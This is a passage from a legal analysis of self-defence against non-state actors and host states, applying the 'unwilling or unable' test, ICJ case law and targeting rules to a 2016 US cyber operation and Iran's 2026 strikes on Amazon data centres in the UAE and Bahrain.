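If deleting files was not a use of force, the United States did not need a right of self-defence to do it. It would need one to bomb the same server or destroy its hardware. Neutrality law could not provide a legal basis for such an attack, because it governs wars between states. Governments that use force against armed groups in a country that has not consented often claim that the country is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat from those groups.

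A Dutch government statement from 2015 sets out the conditions most clearly. The group must have carried out an armed attack, it must be using the third state's territory to do so, and that state must be unable or unwilling to stop it. Any force used must also be necessary and proportionate.

The United States made the claim in a letter to the Security Council on 23 September 2014, when it began bombing the Islamic State in Syria. Iraq had asked for help against attacks launched from Syrian territory. The letter said that a state may defend itself when the government of the country where the threat is located is "unwilling or unable" to prevent such attacks, and that Syria's government could not and would not confront the group's bases effectively. Other governments then sent letters of their own, with different reasoning:

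- Germany wrote in December 2015 that Syria's government did not control the territory from which the group was attacking.
- Norway wrote in 2016 that its measures were directed against the Islamic State and not against Syria.
- France's letter did not use the test at all, as Opinio Juris' *France Fails to Adopt “Unwilling or Unable” in Syria* (2015) points out.

In *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?* (2016), a list they have since updated, Chachko and Deeks count ten states that have explicitly endorsed the test: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel. They find implicit support from Belgium, Iran and South Africa, and objections from Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba, Brazil and Mexico. Mexico goes furthest, denying that Article 51 covers an attack by a private group with no connection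 to a state, whatever the host is willing or able to do.

The count probably overstates support, because Chachko and Deeks classify each state by the closest it has ever come to endorsing the test. Russia is listed as a supporter, although in 2014 it objected to American strikes in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. Members of the Arab League joined the coalition against the Islamic State, but the League condemned Turkey in 2015 for using force in Iraq.

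Support from a dozen or so states would not create a rule for all states. *Unwilling or Unable Test* argues that states as a whole did not accept the test even in the case of Syria. *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* reaches a similar conclusion, and says that the test's supporters have not dealt with basic concerns about the rule of law. One such concern is that the state that wants to use force also decides whether the host state is unwilling or unable to act.

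Defenders of the test reply that it limits force. They argue that a state that has suffered an armed attack by a group already has a right to defend itself, and that the test stops it from entering another country unless that country fails to act. This is persuasive only if the right exists even when no state is responsible for the group's attack. The International Court has been cautious on that question.

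### The Wall opinion and Congo v. Uganda

In December 2003 the UN General Assembly asked the Court about the barrier Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. Israel had described it as self-defence against attacks by Palestinian armed groups. In *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall in the Occupied Palestinian Territory* (2004), the judges said that Article 51 recognises self-defence against an armed attack "by one State against another State". Israel did not claim that a foreign state was responsible for the attacks. The judges added that the threat came from territory Israel controlled.

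Taken alone, the first reason would rule out self-defence against the Islamic State unless a government was behind its attacks. Judges Higgins and Buergenthal objected that Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the armed attack. They were right about the text, which refers only to an attack "against a Member of the United Nations". The second reason makes it easier to argue that the opinion does not apply here, since a group operating from a foreign country, or through servers there, is outside the victim state's control.

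The Court returned to the subject in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Uganda had kept troops in Congo after Congo withdrew its consent, and said it was defending itself against rebels based there. The Court found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government had been involved in the rebels' attacks. Because it could not attribute the attacks to Congo, the Court held that Uganda had no right of self-defence against Congo.

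The Court did not decide whether international law allows self-defence against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. It could avoid the question partly because Uganda's case was weak for other reasons. The Court noted that an internal Ugandan document, which Chachko and Deeks reproduce, referred to securing the country's "legitimate security interests" but did not mention any past armed attack. It also thought that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border did not look proportionate. Judges Kooijmans and Simma wrote separately that a state should be able to defend itself against a sufficiently grave attack by irregular forces.

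Supporters of the test can therefore say that the Court has not ruled it out. But no judgment adopts it, and both decisions treat a state's responsibility for the attack as the normal basis for using force on its territory. Norway's statement that it was acting against the group and not against Syria does not remove the difficulty, because a missile aimed at an armed group's server in Germany, for example, would still strike German territory.

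Another passage of the Congo judgment is more directly relevant to data centres. Uganda had accused Congo of tolerating the rebels. The judges did not accept that the Congolese government's failure to act against them in a remote border area amounted to tolerating them. A government that has not found one customer among the many thousands renting servers on its territory has an even stronger defence against that accusation.

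### A host state that was never told

A host state that nobody has told about a hostile server cannot ordinarily be called unwilling, because a government cannot refuse a request it has not received or deal with a threat it does not know about. A host state might instead be unable to act, but Germany has police, courts and the legal power to order companies to remove material. The Syrian government, by contrast, had lost control of the territory from which the Islamic State was fighting.

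States that use force in another country have usually said that they first asked the authorities there to act. The United States wrote in 1998 that it had repeatedly tried to persuade Sudan and the Taliban to stop cooperating with Osama bin Laden's organisation. Before its 2019 air strike in Pakistan, India said it had given Pakistan information about the camps and urged it to act. These accounts may be self-serving, but they show what the governments thought they had to justify.

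Colombia did not tell Ecuador before it attacked a rebel camp there in 2008. Ecuador protested that it had always cooperated with Colombia and rejected the rebels' presence. The Organization of American States declared that the raid had violated Ecuador's sovereignty.

The best precedent for giving no notice is the American raid that killed bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. American officials feared that a warning would reach bin Laden, who had been living near Pakistan's main military academy. The State Department's legal adviser later defended the raid under principles that included whether the host state was willing and able to act. If a state has specific evidence that someone in the host government would warn the target, it can reasonably infer that a request would fail.

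The Pentagon's case for secrecy in 2016 was more general. News can leak from any government, including the American one, so the risk of a leak does not show that Germany would have refused to help. The wish to hide Cyber Command's capabilities from other adversaries has even less to do with Germany's attitude. Lack of time would also have been a poor excuse, because American agencies spent more than a month debating an operation planned for late September.

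The reports say only that the United States notified about 15 countries, which does not establish that they consented. A government that is told of a plan and says nothing has not clearly agreed to it. The International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility says that a state must express its consent, and that consent cannot be presumed just because the state would have agreed if asked. Valid consent would have removed the sovereignty problem for the acts it covered.

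Giving notice can also help the notifying state's legal case. Many governments accept a duty not to knowingly let their territory be used to harm other states, although the United Kingdom and the United States doubt that the duty is yet binding in cyberspace. If a host state learns which server is involved, has time to act and does nothing, it can no longer claim ignorance, and its inaction becomes evidence that it is unwilling to act. That still would not justify bombing a server full of propaganda, because the Dutch conditions first require an armed attack.

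Cyber Command considered passing some targets to allied partners so that they could act against servers they hosted, according to C4ISRNET's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020). An ally that takes down a server on its own territory violates no other state's sovereignty, though it needs authority under its own law. The United States would have had to share information that it usually keeps secret and trust its allies not to leak it.

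## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres and the position of the host states

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026 were plainly a use of force, unlike the deletion of Islamic State files in 2016. The legal dispute concerns the two host countries, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. The UAE said it was not a party to the war, and Bahrain protested that Iran had violated its sovereignty, but American forces had bases in both. Iran argued that when an attacker uses a country's territory, that country has to accept that the victim may strike back there.

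### The strikes and the damage

Drones directly hit two facilities in Amazon's UAE region, in two of its three availability zones. In Bahrain, a drone came down close enough to a third facility to damage it. Amazon did not say in its announcement what that drone's target was.

Accounts of the timing conflict. RUSI puts the Emirati strikes before sunrise on Sunday 1 March and the Bahraini one later that morning. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, also dates all three strikes to 1 March. Amazon's event log, AWS (2026), is better evidence because the company wrote it during the outages. It records that objects struck the first Emirati data centre at about 4:30 am Pacific time on 1 March, which was 4:30 pm in the UAE. The "before sunrise" account may come from mistaking Pacific time for local time.

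That evening Amazon said the other Emirati zones were working normally. The second Emirati zone and the Bahraini zone failed within minutes of each other at about 06:00 UTC on 2 March, mid-morning in the Gulf. The second and third strikes almost certainly took place that day, although the log records only the failures.

The first strike had limited effects. Fire crews cut the power to the building, but systems that customers had spread over several zones kept running. Amazon's main storage service, S3, which is designed to survive the loss of any one zone, also kept working. After a second zone went down the next morning, S3 and the database service DynamoDB began to fail, and for a time customers could not start new virtual machines anywhere in the Emirati region. Abuwasel lists three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing firm Careem among those reporting outages.

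Amazon at first expected repairs to take at least a day, but on 30 April it said they would take several months. By then the whole Bahraini region was out of service. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* had reported renewed trouble there in late March, and Amazon says it lost a second Bahraini zone in April. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports a later cruise-missile strike on the Bahraini site, which Iranian state media said had "destroyed" it.

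On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore access to anything customers had kept only in the first Emirati zone or only in Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes this as permanent data loss. Amazon said most customers had been able to resume work in other regions. It was still trying to recover data from the other two Emirati zones.

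### Iran's claim of self-defence

Iran said that the American and Israeli attack of 28 February was aggression and gave it a right of self-defence under Article 51. It also said that neighbouring states had let the attackers use their territory, so it could strike what the attackers were using there. If the American campaign had been lawful self-defence, this argument would fail, because no state has a right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. But the American justification was weak, so the rest of Iran's argument still needs an answer.

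Iran's ambassador to the UN, Amir Saeid Iravani, answered complaints from Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain in three letters dated 9 March. According to Eghtesad Online's *Strikes on US Bases Deemed Legitimate Self-Defense* (2026), he wrote that Iran had carried out "necessary and proportionate defensive operations against the bases and facilities of aggressors". He added that Iran had announced these measures in advance and that they did not infringe the sovereignty of the host countries. The claim about sovereignty is hard to accept, since a strike on an American base in Qatar is also a strike on Qatari territory.

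Iran made wider claims in later letters. According to Iran International's *Iran protests to UN and seeks compensation from UAE* (2026), Iravani wrote that any base or facility used to launch or support attacks on Iran could be a legitimate target. Reuters (2026) reports that Iran demanded compensation from the UAE for what it called an "internationally wrongful act". By April Iran wanted full reparation from Bahrain, Jordan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

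#### Article 3(f)

Iran relied on Article 3(f) of the Definition of Aggression, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974. Under this provision, a state commits aggression if it has placed its territory at another state's disposal and allows that state to use it for an act of aggression against a third state. The territory must be used for the attack, so a base or a defence treaty is not enough by itself, as Redaelli and Bultrini point out in *Gulf States and Iran*. A government that has forbidden such use and does not know it is happening has not allowed it.

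In its letters, Iran treats aggression under Article 3(f) of the General Assembly's definition as if it gave Iran a right to use force against the host state. The Assembly wrote the definition mainly to help the Security Council recognise aggression, and Article 6 of the definition leaves the Charter's rules on lawful force unchanged. Iran therefore still had to show an armed attack under Article 51 of the Charter. Iran also invoked an old maxim that nobody may use their own property to injure another's. A state that breaks this rule may owe compensation, but the breach does not entitle the injured state to use force against it.

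Some of Iran's factual claims were specific. In a note of 4 March to Saudi Arabia, Iran complained that tanker aircraft stationed in the kingdom were refuelling warplanes during operations against Iran, and it offered to provide maps. The note appears in *Neighborhood Converted to Complicity in Violation of Jus Cogens*, the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' collection of its diplomatic correspondence. The ministry's summary of its complaints lists military camps, airports, airspace and "other facilities", the only category that could include a data centre.

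According to Abuwasel, the Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes on Amazon's data centres and said the centres supported American military and intelligence networks. Iranian state media said the American military was using AI systems hosted by Amazon, such as Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

### The Gulf states' reply

The National reports that in January the UAE committed itself to neutrality and promised not to let anyone use its airspace, territory or waters for hostile military action against Iran. *The U.S.-Iran War* (Kudrin, 2026) records that the UAE also ruled out logistical support, and that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait gave similar assurances about their territory. On 3 March, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated in *UAE Retains Its Right to Self-Defense* (2026) that the country was "not a party to this war" and had permitted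 no attack from its territory. The ministry said Iran had already attacked the country more than a thousand times.

The six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council answered Iran's legal argument in a joint letter. According to the Bahraini news site GDN Online, they called Iran's use of Article 51 arbitrary and an unsuccessful attempt to justify aggression. Bahrain also accused Iran of violating its territorial integrity and the rules that protect civilians.

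Iran replied that even the Gulf states' statements had not been neutral. On 2 March several of them had joined the United States in condemning Iran's missile and drone attacks, without mentioning the attack on Iran two days earlier. The argument is weak because neutrality governs what a state does in a war and leaves it free to say whom it blames. These governments were also objecting to missiles that had landed on their own territory.

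Iran had a stronger case when it questioned whether the host states had kept their promises, because a declaration of neutrality does not show how a state's bases were actually used. Redaelli and Bultrini write that public information does not always show which base each American strike came from, but that it indicates the Gulf states served as forward operating hubs for the campaign. If American aircraft attacked Iran from an Emirati base, the UAE had either allowed it or failed to prevent it.

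### Resolution 2817

On 11 March the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)* by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. Bahrain had proposed it on behalf of the Gulf Cooperation Council and Jordan, and it had a record 136 co-sponsors. The Council condemned "in the strongest terms" Iran's "egregious attacks" on seven countries, as Mishra (2026) reports in *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*. It demanded that the attacks stop and found that they broke international law and threatened international peace.

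The Council also reaffirmed the seven countries' right of individual and collective self-defence. Better World Campaign's *UN, Explained* reads this as a sign that the Council regarded Iran's strikes as armed attacks. That reading is sensible, because the right arises only if there has been an armed attack. It also implies that the Council rejected Iran's legal argument, since a state has no right of self-defence against strikes that are themselves lawful self-defence.

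Still, the resolution cannot replace a legal analysis of each target. The Council was judging a campaign against seven countries, in which Iran fired at American airbases as well as hotels and oil plants. Russia and China objected that the text ignored the American and Israeli strikes that came first. Iran called the resolution "manifestly unjust" and "legally untenable".

The Council adopted the resolution nine days after the second and third strikes on Amazon's data centres, but before the damage that put the whole Bahraini region out of service. Anyone defending the later damage must therefore explain why Iran continued after the Council had told it to stop.

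### Four positions a host state can be in

Redaelli and Bultrini, two specialists in international law, assess Iran's claim more precisely. They accept that the American and Israeli campaign was unlawful, then ask what Iran could lawfully do about the Gulf states in four situations.

#### No hostile use

A host state that bars the use of its bases for the war has done nothing to Iran, so Iran may not use force on its territory. If Iran does so anyway, the host may defend itself. Redaelli and Bultrini doubt that the Gulf states could have done this in practice, because a strictly neutral state would have to shut the American installations and detain the troops for the rest of the war. The UAE hosts Al Dhafra Air Base, Bahrain hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, and Qatar hosts the operational hub of the American command for the region. All three have defence agreements with the United States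 that depend on these bases.

#### Support

American forces may instead use the bases to move troops, weapons and fuel without launching attacks from them. The host may then be complicit in the campaign. Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles makes a state responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if the helping state knows the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful had it committed the act itself. Kudrin adds that legal scholars read Article 16 as requiring actual knowledge, so it is not enough that the host should have known. The help must also contribute meaningfully to the wrongful act.

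Complicity does not by itself permit force, because the complicit state is responsible for its help but has not necessarily carried out an armed attack. Iran could demand that the help stop, claim reparation, and take countermeasures short of force, such as suspending a trade agreement. Iran would violate Article 2(4) if it bombed a state that had only given such help, and a sufficiently grave strike would give that state a right of self-defence.

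This is hard on an aggressor's victim, which may not attack some of the aggressor's supply lines, but the alternative would be worse. If supplying one side were enough to justify an attack, any government at war could claim to be the victim and bomb the countries that sell its enemy weapons or let its enemy's cargo planes refuel. Most sizeable wars would then spread to the suppliers.

Redaelli and Bultrini call a state in this position non-belligerent. It supports one side and so no longer meets a neutral state's duty of impartiality, but it takes no part in the fighting and is not a party to the conflict. Their examples are Italy and Germany in 2003, which let American forces use bases and transport hubs for the invasion of Iraq, and the European states that have armed Ukraine.

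Not all lawyers accept non-belligerency as a separate status. Those who recognise only neutral states and belligerents would call such a host a neutral state in breach of its duties. The choice between these views has limited effect, because the host is not a party to the war under either, and the Charter still protects its territory. Calling the host non-belligerent does not excuse its support either. A government that arms Ukraine can say it is helping the victim of an invasion, but the Gulf states cannot say the same about help they gave the United States if the campaign against Iran was aggression.

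#### Launching attacks

If American forces attack Iran from a base and the host allows it, Article 3(f) applies. Redaelli and Bultrini think this does not automatically make the host a participant in an armed attack, given the threshold the International Court of Justice set in its Nicaragua judgment. But they conclude that Iran may strike the base in self-defence against the United States, only if the base provides launch, command or support functions that the American attacks depend on, so that disabling it would materially impede them.

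This rule sensibly limits both sides. An attacker cannot protect its bombers by basing them in a neighbouring country, and the defender may not attack the neighbour generally. Force on the host's territory must go no further than ending the base's contribution to the attack, however grave the aggression as a whole. Redaelli and Bultrini write that strikes on other infrastructure would need a "separate and much more demanding" justification, so a strike on a data centre outside the base would need one too.

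If the strike on the base is lawful, the host state has no right of self-defence against it, but any government would still try to shoot down missiles headed for its territory.

On the orthodox view, a host state that allows the launches does not become a party to the war either. Russia invaded Ukraine partly from Belarus in 2022, and an expert mission of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe concluded that this alone had not made Belarus a party. On Redaelli and Bultrini's reasoning, Ukraine could still have struck Russian missile units in Belarus while they were firing.

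#### Direct participation

The host's position changes if its own forces take part, for example by joining combat missions or helping to choose targets. If their conduct is serious enough to amount to an armed attack, Iran may defend itself against the host as well as the United States. The host also becomes a party to the war, and Iran may target its armed forces and other military objectives. According to Redaelli and Bultrini, party status under the ICRC's approach depends on whether the state's contribution directly affects the enemy's ability to fight and forms part of joint operations. Supplying intelligence that another army immediately uses in an attack can be enough.

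### The argument that hosting bases forfeits protection

Iranian scholars defend a wider right to use force. *Neutrality in the International Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), an article by a legal scholar at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran, argues that the Gulf states could not both declare neutrality and host one side's bases. It adds that if these states were unable or unwilling to control the bases, the bases became military objectives that Iran could strike in self-defence. The United States made a very similar claim when it began bombing the Islamic State in Syria, though Iran applied it to the forces of another state.

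The British military manual's rule on neutral states that do not stop the enemy also supports the argument. Kudrin cites similar rules in a manual on air and missile warfare and in the US Navy's handbook. A government whose own manual contains such a rule would struggle to argue that Iran could never attack American forces in the Gulf.

Kudrin also relies on Article 3 of the fifth Hague Convention to argue that a base a foreign army built in peacetime is still subject to neutrality law. The article forbids a belligerent to use radio stations and similar equipment for communicating with armed forces if it set them up on neutral territory before the war. Applying it to an airbase therefore stretches the wording. A server room that an army installed for itself is a closer fit, but the article exempts stations open for public messages, so it probably exempts a commercial cloud too.

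The Iranian argument conflates the law of armed conflict with the law of self-defence. Even if a base is a military objective, the UN Charter governs whether Iran may use force on Qatari or Emirati territory. Article 103 gives the Charter priority over conflicting treaties such as the Hague Convention. The British manual keeps its rule on neutral territory but states that the Charter has largely superseded traditional neutrality law.

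Redaelli and Bultrini and those who disagree with them would all let Iran strike a base that is launching attacks, if nothing else would stop the attacks. They disagree about whether Iran may strike a base that only supports the campaign, and about whether the justification is the host state's failure or what the base does. Even the Iranian article claims a right to target only "belligerent facilities", and an American company's building does not become one because there is an American airbase in the same country.

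### The same positions applied to a data centre

Redaelli and Bultrini were writing about military bases, whereas a host government may not know who rents servers in a commercial data centre. Each facility also needs its own assessment. Bombers taking off from Al Dhafra may justify a strike on that base, but they do not justify one on a server hall elsewhere in the UAE.

#### No military work

Destroying a data centre that gives the attackers no support cannot help to stop their attack. Such a strike therefore fails the test of necessity, even if the host state lets the attackers use its airbases. It also fails the test of proportionality in self-defence, because any force against the building exceeds what defence requires.

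Iran might still have had reasons for such a strike. RUSI suggests that it wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, disrupt daily life, and send a message to everyone who supports American military power. But force intended to make states suffer for an alliance is a reprisal, and the Charter does not allow armed reprisals, even though a state under attack may hope that pressure on its neighbours will end the war sooner.

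#### Logistics

If American forces had used the servers to schedule fuel and spare parts for the air campaign, the host state would be complicit only if its government knew about this and let it continue. Even then, Iran could take only measures short of force against the host.

Iran could answer that it was striking an American operation and not the host, and that support functions can expose a base to attack. But they do so only if the attack Iran is responding to depends on them, which would seldom be true of logistics software. If the software fails, aircraft can keep flying on fuel that has already arrived, staff can work from copies of the data, and operations may not be affected for days. That delay also gives Iran time to ask the host government to end the contract, which makes it harder to justify force as necessary. The strikes would also be hard to justify as proportionate, because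 wrecking two zones on which a country's banks depend is a large amount of force to use to delay some deliveries.

#### Live targeting software

Iran's case would be much stronger if the servers were being used to select that night's targets. Article 3(f) would still fit badly, since the UAE licensed a company to run a data centre and did not hand territory to the American military. But a state may have the right to strike a facility that an attack depends on even if the host has done nothing wrong, and a data centre could be such a facility, as an airbase can.

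Whether a strike met the test of necessity would then depend on how the military user had set up its software. The first strike in the Emirates would have caused little disruption to a user with copies in other zones, so destroying one building might gain Iran nothing. Losing a second zone did severely disrupt the cloud region, but a prepared customer could switch to Europe or the United States. An interruption of a few hours could still save lives if it prevented a raid planned for that night. Iran would need some evidence that the interruption would prevent the raid, and could use no more force than that required.

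Iran would also need to have considered alternatives to force. It could hardly ask the United States to cut off its own military, but the UAE had publicly promised to permit neither attacks nor logistical support, and Iran could have asked it to keep that promise. Iran's note to Saudi Arabia about the tanker aircraft shows that it could send a neighbour a specific complaint during the war. Because Iran was being bombed, a deadline of a few hours might have been reasonable. If the UAE had refused or missed the deadline, Iran's claim that only force would work would have been far more credible.

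#### Joint operation with the host's forces

The last possibility is that Emirati officers worked with Americans on the system, for instance by approving targets in Iran. The UAE would then be taking part in the attack, so Iran could defend itself against both states without first asking the UAE for help. Each strike would still have to serve that defence, and a payroll server is not a more useful target because it belongs to an enemy state's ministry.

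Air defence makes a host state's position difficult to identify. A neutral state may shoot down missiles that enter its airspace without becoming a belligerent. But Kudrin points out that Gulf air defences connect to American command networks, and that an interception over Qatar may save American refuelling aircraft as well as Qatari civilians. The UAE is defending itself if its radar data on an American-run server only guides interceptors, but it may be contributing to an attack if American planners use the same data to bomb Iranian launchers. Looking at the building would not show Iran how the data is used, and even breaking into the network might not.

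### What Iran did not show

A state that uses force in self-defence has to prove the facts that justify it, as the International Court of Justice held against the United States in the Oil Platforms case. Iran has not shown publicly that American forces were using either of the Emirati data centres it hit. Amazon does serve the American military, as one of four companies on a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, but the contract does not show that any military work was running in the Gulf. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether any was.

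According to RUSI, the Revolutionary Guards told state media that the attacks were meant to identify what part the facilities played in supporting enemy military and intelligence activity. This comes close to admitting that Iran did not know the facilities' role when it attacked them, in which case it had not established that the attacks were necessary.

There is also no public evidence that the strikes interrupted any American operation, that the Emirati government knew of military work in the buildings, or that Emirati forces took part in it. In its letters to the UN, as reported, Iran complains of bases and facilities but does not name any data centre. On this evidence, the two Emirati buildings must be treated as data centres that did no military work. The strikes on them violated the UAE's rights even if the American campaign was aggression and Iran had the right to fight back against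 the United States.

It is less certain that the drone in the first strike in Bahrain was meant for the data centre. If Iran was aiming at an American installation that was taking part in the attack, the strike's legality depends on that installation, and the damage to Amazon was incidental. That explanation would not apply to the later cruise-missile strike, which Iranian state media presented as the destruction of the data centre.

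Evidence of military use could still emerge, but it might be of limited help to Iran. If Iran learned only after a strike that targeting software was running in the building, it could not have judged the strike necessary for that reason. Similarly, it counted against the United States that its attack on the R-4 oil platform was unplanned.

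## Whether the Amazon data centres were lawful targets

Iran probably had no right to use force against the Amazon buildings in the Emirates, but the law of armed conflict applies its own test to each strike, regardless of who was entitled to start the fighting. An attacker may strike only military objectives, and must limit the harm to civilians when doing so.

The wartime rules applied even though the UAE said it was not a party to the war. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, explains that Iran began an armed conflict with the UAE and Bahrain by bombarding them. Iran, Israel and the United States have never joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty containing the main modern rules on targeting, so those rules bind them only as customary law. The treaty's definition of a military objective is customary law, and the American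 military's Law of War Manual repeats it.

### The two-part test

Under Article 52 of the protocol, an object is a lawful target only if it meets two conditions. It must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is civilian, and attacking it is unlawful. The law has no intermediate category for dual-use objects.

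A commercial data centre is rarely a military objective by its nature, or by its location unless it stands on a military base. The Amazon case therefore depends on the buildings' use (what armed forces were doing with them) and purpose (what armed forces intended to do with them later).

The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2024) requires a close connection between an object's use and the fighting, as when a power station supplies a military headquarters. Klonowska and Schmitt consider this part of the test fairly easy to meet. Using a data centre to process military intelligence, plan operations or run military AI would be enough, but using it to hold personnel files for civilian government employees with no link to the armed forces, such as park rangers, would not.

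A contribution to military action can be purely defensive. If Emirati officers had run air-defence software on Amazon's machines, for example, those machines would have contributed to military action against Iran's drones.

The second part of the test excludes many of governments' reasons for bombing infrastructure. According to the ICRC, forcing an enemy to negotiate, intimidating its leaders and weakening its economy are irrelevant to whether an object is a military objective. If Iran wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, that aim could not make a data centre a lawful target.

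The ICRC also rejects classifying a whole communications network in advance. SMEX, a digital-rights group, reports that ten days after the first strikes, Iran's Tasnim news agency published a list of about 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies, calling them "enemy technology infrastructure". A list like this cannot replace an assessment of each building, because a company's name does not show what its machines are doing.

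### Backup copies and military advantage

Specialists disagree about whether a strike still offers a definite advantage when the enemy has a copy of its data or software elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt think it does, but a smaller one. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, law professors at the US Military Academy, suggests that copies in several places may remove the advantage. UNIDIR's position is that any assessment of the advantage must ignore backups.

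UNIDIR's position is hard to reconcile with the wording of the test, under which military advantage depends on the circumstances at the time. A working copy in Frankfurt is one of those circumstances. The position does have practical appeal, because attackers can rarely find out what backups exist.

The other two views are easier to reconcile, because much depends on what the strike destroys. Burning one of five copies of a satellite-image archive gains the attacker almost nothing, but destroying the machines that run an army's planning software delays the army's work and reduces its processing power, even if it can resume elsewhere. The size of the advantage affects whether the building is a military objective, and a smaller advantage also justifies less harm to civilians.

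### What is known about military use of the buildings

Klonowska and Schmitt stress that to be a target, a particular building must be serving the military or be certain to do so later. Amazon shares a Pentagon cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but that does not make every Amazon building a target.

Much of the Pentagon's cloud work runs in separate facilities in the United States. The Intercept reports that Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, served from Iowa and Virginia, and that Oracle has Pentagon facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. Amazon also has regions for the Pentagon alone but does not publish their locations. Google serves the Pentagon through either its ordinary public cloud or smaller networks with no internet connection, depending on how sensitive the data is.

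American rules also require contractors to keep military data in the United States unless it is on Defense Department premises or an authorised official allows an exception. The Gulf buildings were not on American bases, so storing such data there would have needed an official's permission. Klonowska and Schmitt know of no such permission and doubt that officials would have given it for classified data.

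The American data-location rule makes military use of the buildings less likely but does not rule it out. Armed forces often want AI software to run close to the fighting, because data takes longer to travel to a distant server and back. For that reason, Klonowska and Schmitt think any military customer in the Gulf was more likely to be running AI than storing data. The rule also does not stop other countries' armed forces from renting machines there.

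American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the campaign against Iran, and Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's cloud. But Amazon has data centres in many countries, and nobody has published evidence that Claude was being run for military work in these data centres, or that any army was using them.

### Doubt and the duty to check first

Article 57 of the protocol requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) points out that an attacker may not hit a building first and find out afterwards what it was for. The Revolutionary Guards said they struck the data centres to find out what part the centres played, which reverses the required order.

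If the attacker is still in doubt after checking, it must presume that the building is civilian. The United States used to deny that this was customary law. The original 2015 text of its Law of War Manual stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists" (quoted in Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, 2023). The manual argued that a presumption could encourage defenders to neglect their duty to keep military objectives away from civilians. Critics objected strongly, and since 2023 the manual has told commanders to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. This makes it harder for Iran to argue that the presumption binds only members of the protocol.

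No rule sets a percentage of certainty that an attacker must reach before treating a building as a military target. Klonowska and Schmitt describe a range from speculation to certainty, and say the amount of doubt an attacker may accept depends on factors such as the value of the target and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. Intercepted traffic between an air force headquarters and a particular building could be good evidence of military use, but an American company's name on the gate is very weak evidence of it.

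Good evidence is hard to get because cloud providers move work between sites according to demand, and outsiders cannot easily see which programs are running where. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even the providers often cannot tell. The presumption therefore has the drawback of helping armies that hide their software in commercial clouds. But without it, an attacker could justify bombing almost any commercial data centre by arguing that nobody could rule out a military customer.

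Whether an attack was lawful depends on what the attacker knew or could reasonably have found out beforehand. A strike is therefore not unlawful merely because the attacker made a reasonable mistake, and an attacker cannot justify a strike by pointing to a military server discovered only afterwards.

Klonowska and Schmitt give no definite verdict because so much is unknown, but Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call the strikes likely war crimes. On the public evidence, Iran should have treated the two Emirati buildings as civilian, so the strikes on them were unlawful. Whether they were war crimes also depends on what the people who ordered them knew and intended, and little about that is public.

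### The threat against Stargate

On 3 April 2026 Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Revolutionary Guards said Iran would destroy the Stargate campus, a group of AI data centres under construction in Abu Dhabi, if the United States carried out its threats to bomb Iranian power plants. According to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), this was the first time the Guards had named a particular site in such a threat. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate. Its first phase, with a capacity of 200 megawatts, was due to open by the end of 2026.

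The campus was not running in April, so no army could have been using it. It could be a military objective only because of its purpose, meaning its future use, and lawyers disagree about how sure of that use an attacker must be. Klonowska and Schmitt require near-certainty. The American manual is much looser and refers to "intended or possible use in the future". Mark Lattimer of the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights quotes that phrase in *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (Lieber Institute, 2026) and suggests that "purpose" may be the most ambiguous part of the definition of a military objective, because an attacker has to guess the enemy's intentions.

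Alcala and Nasu give "purpose" a broad meaning, as the manual does. They argue that a contract for the military use of a data centre's equipment can be enough to show the enemy's intent. They add that servers could qualify because of their capabilities, for example if their exceptional processing power would let an army simulate battles in real time.

On the strict reading, Stargate was clearly civilian, since nobody had published a plan to run military software there. Asia Society reports that OpenAI has described the project as developed in "close coordination" with the US government, but governments support many commercial projects. Oracle is also a cloud supplier under a general contract with the Pentagon, but that contract is not an agreement to use the machines in Abu Dhabi.

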